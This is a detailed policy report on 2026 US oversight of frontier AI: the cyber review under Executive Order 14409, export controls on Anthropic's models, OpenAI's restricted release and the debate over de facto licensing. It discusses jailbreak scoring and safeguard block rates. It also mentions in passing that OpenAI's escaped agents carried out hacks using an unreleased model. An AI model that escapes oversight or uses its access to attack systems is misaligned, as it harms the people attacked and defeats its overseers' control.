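It could also improve developers' incentives. Before launching Fable, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, and set its filters to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and users complained. A rival with looser filters can offer a less annoying product, so the more careful company is at a commercial disadvantage. A common minimum would reduce that disadvantage.

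A law would also be more predictable, which appeals even to people who dislike regulation. Londoño opposes FDA-style approval for AI but thinks the current arrangement may be worse, because nobody knows what makes a model too dangerous to release or safe enough to bring back. He argues that a law passed by Congress would require officials to publish their reasons and allow companies to appeal. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

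Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has begun drafting a way to score jailbreaks, which is part of what a pass mark would need. The proposal scores a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. This would help officials compare jailbreaks, but someone would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model.

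### Arguments against it

That decision is hard partly because no developer can promise perfect safeguards, though The Decoder suggested that the US government might be asking Anthropic to do so. A more realistic standard would tolerate some failures, but even a high block rate can be misleading. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A useful pass mark would have to specify how many attempts the testers make and how much harm a successful one could do.

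Buyers may not read the details of a government test, and official approval can make them less careful. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI developer can also change a model or its filters after the test, while the announcement that the model passed stays online.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that any test or approval required before release could easily be rushed, because companies have strong reasons to launch fast. She wants evaluators to assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them. This would also catch dangers that arise inside the company, such as theft of an unreleased model.

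Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a serious risk here because the companies know the most about testing. Anthropic has offered staff, computing power, evaluations and tools to the government. CAISI has a small budget and could use the help, but a developer that supplies the test may shape it to suit its own model. The Commerce Department also promotes American AI abroad, so it has a reason to want American models to pass. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Londoño raises the opposite danger, that officials would use an approval power to punish companies they dislike.

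If an approved AI model causes harm, a government that set a binding pass mark could face claims that it would not face for an informal evaluation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a couple who had overpaid for a house after a careless federal appraisal could not sue the government for misinforming them. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the court allowed a suit over a polio vaccine to proceed, because the family alleged that officials had approved the vaccine without test data that the rules required.

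Approval can protect the manufacturer as well. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred an injured patient's claims under state law. That ruling depended on a clause in the medical devices statute. An AI law would not have to include such a clause, but developers would have good reason to lobby for one. If it were included, people harmed by a model that had passed the government's test could have nobody to sue.

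CAISI could give buyers much of the same information without declaring that a model had passed. It could publish which version it tested, with which safeguards, for how long, and what its testers got the model to do. Crash-test ratings work in roughly this way, though an AI rating would be harder to interpret. More protection in a crash is always better, but a model with a high hacking score could help an attacker as well as a company defending its network.

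## How does the 2026 US review of unreleased models work?

Executive Order 14409, which the White House published in June 2026, created the closest thing the United States has to a public procedure for reviewing frontier models before release. The procedure is voluntary for developers and covers only the danger of hacking. Officials finished a more detailed framework in early August but have not published it, so most of what the public knows about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

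### The procedure in section 3

Much of the order is about defending computer networks. In section 2, for example, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3 deals with unreleased models. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a procedure that works roughly like this:

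1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer whose unfinished model might qualify asks the government whether it does.
3. The director of the NSA decides.
4. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
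5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early.

If the benchmark were public, foreign hackers could see which abilities American agencies fear most, and developers could tune their models to it. But because it is secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, the law firm Ropes & Gray warns. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. An engineer might therefore have to fix a weakness without being allowed to read the test that revealed it.

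The order is unclear about what the NSA's director decides. It directs agencies to "determine the threshold" and assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether each model meets it, or both. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. Either way, the NSA must learn something about a model's hacking ability before its director can designate the model. A developer will therefore have to provide some access, or its own test results, before the 30 days start, and the order sets no time limit for this stage.

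The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that allowed only two days of access would still comply. In return for access, the government is to accept "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use. The limits on use may matter a good deal to a developer. On 5 June Trump issued a related memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a developer will want to know whether the reviewers may also use its model in the agency's own operations.

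The order does not define "trusted partner" or set criteria for choosing one, though the word "other" implies that the government counts as one. The stated purpose of early access is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, and section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive covered models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection. Many partners are probably already customers of the developers, since the government has said it drew their names from the developers' customer lists.

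Section 3(c) disclaims licensing. Trump gave up little by including it because, as Just Security points out, he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it. The disclaimer also covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves all powers agencies have under other laws and states that the order gives nobody a right to sue the government. The Commerce Department could therefore impose export controls on two of Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order.

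### Who leads and who advises

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only advises the bodies that lead the work, and the clause on designation does not mention it.

| Body or official | Designing the benchmark and framework | Designating a model |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads | Not named |
| NSA | Leads | Decides |
| CISA | Leads | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted |
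| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consulted | Not named |

The Treasury's place in the first group makes sense because it is the department responsible for protecting banks from cyberattacks, and it also runs the new clearinghouse.

CAISI does not appear in the order, even though Commerce calls the centre industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and CAISI had signed three new agreements with developers four weeks earlier. A developer whose model is good at hacking now has to deal with the NSA and several other bodies as well, so it loses some of the convenience of dealing with one office. CAISI keeps its agreements and, with them, its unclassified tests for biological and chemical dangers, which the order doesn't cover.

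According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that the instruction for CAISI to stop publishing evaluations was a pause while officials carried out the order. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, CAISI's methods may still be in use despite its loss of rank. CAISI could also regain influence if its senior officials move to the White House as planned.

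### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, the government's 30 days of access end on the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, which comes before public release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) pointed this out the day after Trump signed the order. Many summaries get it wrong. Breaking Defense (2026), for example, describes agencies and trusted partners getting access for 30 days before public release.

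Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a few banks and security companies on 1 March 2027 and to sell it to everyone from 15 April. If it allows the government the full 30 days, the dates might be these:

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer asks whether its model is covered |
| 25 January | The NSA's director designates it |
| 30 January | Government access begins |
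| 1 March | The 30 days end, and trusted partners receive the model |
| 15 April | Public release |

The government gets the model 75 days before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, government access would begin on 16 March, 15 days after the partners got the model. A reviewer who then found that the model could break into a power company's network would be warning about something outsiders could already use it to do.

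The order sets only the interval between 30 January and 1 March. The developer chose the other dates, and could have waited one day or one year between releasing the model to partners and releasing it to the public. The order also does not specify whether the government must give up its access on 1 March. If a developer wanted to release a model to everyone at once, with no partner stage, the order provides no date from which to count back.

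Just Security draws a more pessimistic conclusion, that the government and a developer could restrict a model to favoured partners indefinitely. The text allows this. But a company that has spent heavily on a model usually wants to sell it widely, so it would probably agree only under pressure or if the partners paid very well.

### The May draft

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but pulled it, reportedly because he feared it would hold American developers back in competition with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). BGR Group, a lobbying firm, says he pulled it hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns.

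The draft would have given the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted only 14. If the draft counted its days to the same point as the signed order, government access in the example could have begun on 1 December 2026, or on 15 February 2027 with a 14-day limit.

The difference is large for a company in a close race. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that American models lead in hacking by four months. A three-month review before even the trusted partners could use a model might have erased most of that lead.

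The draft had the lead agencies consult the director of NIST, but the signed order also brings in the commerce secretary, Lutnick, whom they consult "through" the director. This gives him a formal role in the consultation but leaves the Commerce Department in an advisory role.

Sean Cooksey of BGR Group, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered the shorter period a minor win for the industry in an order that was otherwise practically the same. *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, treats the difference as more important and calls the order friendlier to industry than the leaked drafts had suggested. Cooksey's view is more convincing if the worry is that a voluntary system will later become compulsory, because the benchmark, the designation and the joint choice of partners all remained in the order.

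### The reporting duty of 2023

Cooperation is voluntary under Trump's order, but President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department. They had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and how the models had performed in red-team tests. The requirement applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. In September 2024 BIS proposed collecting reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

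The 2023 duty required developers to report their test results, but not to share their models. Under the 2026 order, the government asks for the model itself, and developers can refuse. When they agree, government evaluators can learn far more from the model than they could from the developer's account of it.

The two orders also select models differently. A developer can work out the number of operations before training begins, so under the 2023 order it knew early whether the duty applied. California, New York and Illinois still use the 10²⁶ threshold in their own laws, as Latham & Watkins notes. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a benchmark that measures dangerous ability directly a "sturdier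 foundation". That is right in principle, but nobody outside the government can check how well the classified benchmark works.

### What is known of the August framework

An unnamed White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies at the White House. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia as attending, and reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) adds Microsoft to the list.

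The order told agencies to design the framework with developers, but it is less clear how much developers had helped to write it. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported on the morning of the meeting that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen details. Both reports could be accurate if the three companies saw a draft but not the final text.

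| Subject | What reporters learned | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Unnamed sources briefed on the meetings, in Axios |
| Stage of development | As close to public release as possible | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| Storage | High-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses a model | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
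| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| Tests | Classified | The text of the order |
| Trusted partners | No names or criteria | No disclosure |

The reported definition is wider than the order's in one respect, because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons as well as hacking. It is narrower in another, because the sources told Axios that the framework leaves out open-weight models, which the order does not exclude. They said the framework also disclaims any restriction on those models after release and does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". These vague terms give officials a lot of room to decide which models to ask for, even if the classified threshold is exact.

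Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but did not specify whose employees. Nolan thinks this may mean the developer's own staff, which would stop a company from using its new model internally while the government examined it. It seems more likely to mean government staff, because the rule appeared alongside those on secure storage and access logs, and the order requires protection against insider risk when the government has a model. Developers would also struggle to fix whatever the reviewers found if their staff were locked out.

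The word "stored" also raises the question of whether developers must hand over a copy of the weights so that the classified test can run on a secure government system.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The British government did not respond to questions about this, and the European Union declined to comment. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), this and the question of which models the framework covers were still unresolved on 13 October.

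Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force in the autumn, after officials had finished the framework. Order 14409 gives it no role, and it is unclear whether the force has since taken over any part of the review.

### The case for the design

Even some critics of the order see value in its structure. Vinh Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, credits the order in the Council's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* with supplying an institutional framework for reviewing new systems, though he calls the definition of a covered model the hardest part to carry out. Staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) similarly expect the combination of classified benchmarks, a way to identify the most dangerous models, and closer coordination with industry to be useful for later risks too.

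The NSA is a defensible choice to run the test. A civilian agency can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but the NSA knows which flaws foreign governments already exploit, so it can tell whether the model would give them anything new. Developers may also reveal more to an agency that is used to keeping secrets.

The partner stage gives defenders a head start that testing alone would not provide. The order adds the clearinghouse to check reported flaws and distribute fixes, which a small bank or rural hospital could not do on its own.

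### The gaps

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, identifies three ways the voluntary review could miss a dangerous model: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money, so the agencies must pay for their work from existing budgets. The Treasury had made no specific request to fund the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. If federal systems hold sensitive details about many frontier models, they also become an attractive target for hackers.

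Raul Brens, in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, doubts that thirty days gives institutions enough time, especially those already short of capacity. As a rough comparison, CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out. At that pace, the developer of a covered model would have about a week to fix any weakness before the trusted partners got access.

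Asking for nearly finished models adds to this problem. Reviewers can test something close to what customers will use, but by then the developer has announced dates and signed contracts, and is least willing to retrain. The review also misses the months when the company's own staff and software agents use the model. Nolan notes that many earlier proposals also left out this internal use, and that an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in recent hacks by the company's escaped agents.

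Leaving out open models is harder to defend. Although the government can still test them after release, testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because an open release can't be undone. Some developers of open models aren't pleased to be exempt, either. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

Smaller companies have a related complaint. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. The government designs the framework with developers, but only some attended the briefing, so the largest companies have had a chance to shape rules that their rivals cannot read. Ropes & Gray expects that the choice of partners could also create a tiered market, in which some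 customers regularly get the best models before their competitors.

Critics also object to the NSA's double role. The Federation of American Scientists argues that if the agency's director both sets the standard and applies it, nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors, with the government still making the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not rely on AI developers for money. But they depend on government contracts, many from the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA.

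The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. This would be easier to adopt than its other proposal, since a list of qualifications for a bank or a water company would not have to reveal anything about the classified test. A rejected company could then at least see which requirement it had failed.

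## Can a developer in the United States refuse?

No US law requires a developer to show the government an unreleased model, so a company can refuse a test. It can also refuse a request to delay a launch. But it cannot safely ignore an export-control order, because violations carry criminal penalties. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic such an order in June 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI held back a model at the government's request. Critics now argue that the United States licenses frontier models without admitting it. Whether they are right depends largely on how free OpenAI was to refuse.

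### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late February and early March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the government's record justifying these actions as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

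Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report, quotes him as requiring an "individually-validated license" "until further notice". He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

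Anthropic could still serve Americans under the letter, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complied under protest, objecting that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern and that if one narrow weakness justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything new.

The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later defended the order before a House committee. A congresswoman asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported. When she asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

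His answer matters to any company that lets CAISI test its models, because BIS may rely on what CAISI finds. Kessler did not describe CAISI's findings about Fable. Anthropic later said that CAISI's researchers had a high opinion of the safeguards. If they already held that opinion on 12 June, their work gave little support to the order.

Opposition to the order grew quickly. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Meanwhile, Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials almost every day.

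### The terms of Fable's return

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. In a letter of 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable was publicly available again the next day.

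The second letter was based on Anthropic's promises to fix weaknesses, report misuse and work on protocols for these and later models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments".

Anthropic's 2024 testing agreement with CAISI was voluntary, and its public terms included no penalty for leaving. The company has since made promises about models it has not yet built, and Commerce has said it may restrict Fable and Mythos again if Anthropic breaks those promises.

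The reported terms do not specify what the protocols must contain, but Anthropic's own list of commitments gives more detail. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic says it will give government partners earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests. It also says it will tell officials about serious jailbreaks and share its reports on malicious users with them before publication. Anthropic describes the list as a mix of existing practice and new proposals, so it is unclear which items Lutnick could treat as conditions.

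Anthropic also trained a new filter to stop the technique Amazon's researchers had found. The filter blocks it more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. An unnamed company source told Thomas and colleagues that the software flaws behind the government's concern were already known and patched.

Lutnick described the aim more broadly, writing on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove 2026). He may have meant only security, but a requirement that a model suit US interests could cover almost anything, including how it answers political questions.

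### OpenAI's limited release

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Neither office can order a company to delay a wider release.

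OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it made the three versions of the model, Sol, Terra and Luna, available to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved those companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had shared their participation with the government. If Axios is right, officials had a veto over OpenAI's first customers, but OpenAI's wording could also mean that officials only received the list.

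Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI objected to the process. It wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the process "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI said it had accepted the limit as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

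Broad release followed on 9 July. The day before, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" after more testing by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. A White House official objected to that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

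The official was right about the law. In practice, though, OpenAI waited until the government no longer wanted it to, and this is what Axios's source was describing.

### How an export control reaches an online model

BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act, which covers "dual-use" exports, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, and usually publishes a list of controlled items so that every exporter can see which ones need a licence.

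Lutnick used a faster method, an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters were about particular customers, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreign national, a scope Just Security calls unprecedented.

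Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 744.22(b) of the regulations. Its text, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lets the bureau require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. BIS presumes that it will refuse any licence application under this section, so Anthropic had little hope of getting one.

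Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence has a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. Using that worry to restrict people in every country, however, has no precedent. Commerce could answer that a Russian officer can open an account through a Canadian company. But Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a ban this broad makes sense only if Fable's safeguards were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

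The other power, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, the same section requires. Kessler has said that is-informed letters do not need the interagency review that licences do. His statement doesn't fully answer them, because they also asked about the emerging-technology power.

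### What exactly was the export?

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable to check her code. Her question goes to a server and she gets back an answer, but she never receives a copy of the model. Commerce can control this exchange only if some part of it is an export of something the regulations cover.

The rules also treat some events inside the United States as exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and it is how the order could apply to Anthropic's foreign staff.

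| Possible export | Why it might count | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | Customers never receive them, so the control would mainly affect foreign staff who handle them |
| The model's answers | "Technology" includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer might contain such information | Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify the controlled items |
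| Use of the model over the internet | A rival could ask enough questions to train a similar model on the answers, which is called distillation | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit best, but controlling them could prevent Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the problem the government wanted fixed. He also suggests the argument about answers.

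Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that remote use of Fable is probably not an export. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a conversation with Fable a deemed export.

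BIS's past advice also counts against the order. Three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support the view that using software remotely is not an export, and all three were still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power today. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law just to settle a doubt.

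Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on 15 June, before the letter was public. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, which came out after Bloomberg had published the text, called the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain", and this later judgement deserves more weight. Commerce's argument is decent for foreign employees who handle the weights but weak for customers who only type questions.

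### Who can review the order?

Federal agencies normally have to give notice before making a rule, and people harmed by an agency's decision can normally ask a court to review it. These protections come mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act, but Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from those parts of the act.

A court could still hear some claims. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court held that, under a similar exemption in an earlier export law, courts could still decide whether officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded the authority Congress gave them. A developer could therefore argue that remote use is not an export, but it would have much more trouble arguing that Commerce had misjudged the danger.

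Part 756 of the regulations also lets a person directly harmed by a BIS action appeal it to the under secretary, with some exceptions. It is unclear whether an is-informed letter can be appealed this way. If it can, Anthropic would have had to ask Under Secretary Kessler to overrule a letter signed by his boss.

Anthropic negotiated instead. It was still fighting the supply-chain designation in court more than three months after the government imposed it, and the company could not leave its best models offline for that long.

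One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue, on 23 June. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable, and it argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether Commerce had the power it used.

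### The claim that this is licensing

Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". Conner uses almost the same words in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the progressive Center for American Progress. Conner repeated the charge in the legal publication *Lawfare* in October, so these last two pieces represent one person's view.

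Other critics share the worry, though they may not call the system licensing. The free-market R Street Institute asks whether the government now has a "kill-switch" for American AI companies. Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "simply cartoonish". In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight objects that officials bypassed their own voluntary framework and used the "least answerable instrument" available.

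The argument has four steps:

1. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement.
2. The Commerce Department can force a model off the market anyway, under other laws.
3. Developers know this.
4. So when officials ask a developer to wait, the request carries a threat, and the developer needs their agreement in practice.

Nobody disputes the first step, and it doesn't help the administration much, since the disclaimer covers only one section of the order.

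The second step is true in practice even if the June order was unlawful, because Anthropic lost access to its customers at once and no court ruled in time to help. Anthropic took Fable away from Americans because it couldn't tell who was American. But critics rarely mention that a developer could obey the same order and keep its US business if it verified its customers' nationality. It would still lose its foreign customers and the help of many of its own researchers, so the threat would remain serious.

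Kessler gave the best evidence for the third step when Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He answered that any company tempted to stray from the order's procedure had now seen that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to stop a model from spreading. An official running a voluntary framework would not normally mention penalties for staying out of it.

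The fourth step is an inference about what companies think. It fits OpenAI's behaviour, but so do other explanations. No public evidence shows that an official threatened OpenAI, and Conner himself describes the threat as implicit.

"Licensing" may not be the right word. Under an ordinary licensing law, nobody may sell the product without permission, and applicants can read the conditions and appeal a refusal. Most AI models reach the market without federal review. Londoño complains that, for the few most capable models, companies face the burden of approval with none of the protections of a licensing law. Conner warns that officials could quietly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. Nothing suggests that they have done this, but no published rule forbids it.

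The claim is close to the truth for Anthropic, because Commerce has made the company's freedom to sell two existing models depend on promises about future ones. It is plausible but unproven for OpenAI, and an exaggeration for the industry as a whole.

### How strong are the replies?

Defenders of the administration can point out that Commerce has publicly used this power only once, on national security grounds, and stopped using it within three weeks. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, allows that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, but also that it may have been misguided or disproportionate. Even Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same.

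But a threat can work even if it is rarely carried out, and Commerce withdrew the order only after obtaining promises. The order also singled out one company. Rozenshtein notes that in June the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. That is evidence against a general licensing system, but it also makes it more likely that the quarrel with Anthropic affected the decision, especially as Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

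Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Anthropic had already kept an earlier Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking abilities. When OpenAI announced the limited launch of GPT-5.6, it mentioned the government's request, but also wrote that it was phasing the release partly because tests could not capture every way people might use the model. Its tests on web browsers had found that GPT-5.6 could identify flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but could not carry out a complete attack by itself.

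Altman's comments weaken this explanation. According to the Center for American Progress, he called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open-access launch. OpenAI may have thought some caution was warranted, but the government's request still changed its plans.

Both companies had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to do this wants to look cooperative and avoid a public fight. It is also especially vulnerable to an order that shuts off its main product. The planned share sales could therefore explain either why the companies would agree willingly or why they would give in to pressure.

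Some people defend the power itself. A president may learn that a model already on sale can help attackers shut down a hospital network, and have no time to wait for Congress. Amodei himself had called for a power to block dangerous models days before the order. Conner thinks Congress may need to grant such a power temporarily. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that officials lack proportionate remedies, which leaves them with blunt tools and closed-door pressure.

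This is a good argument for having an emergency power, but it doesn't address the complaint about licensing, which concerns ordinary launches as well as emergencies. The June order was also a poor model for such a power because it had no end date and gave Anthropic no details of the danger. And a control on American exports couldn't do anything about a Chinese model with the same abilities and weaker safeguards, as Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute pointed out when the controls ended.

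In a more orderly approach suggested by Mayer Brown, BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in a temporary category for items not yet on its main list. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence. But BIS would be openly licensing models, which the administration says it does not want.

### Telling consent from pressure

A developer's agreement to testing is weak evidence of pressure, because Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed in 2024 to let the government test their models, long before anyone had used export controls against a model. Delaying a launch is stronger evidence. Axios knew of no earlier request for a delay, and the request to OpenAI became public 13 days after the order to Anthropic. The timing doesn't prove that the order led to the request, since officials might have asked for a delay anyway. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's most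 capable model for cybersecurity, and Trump's executive order was only three weeks old.

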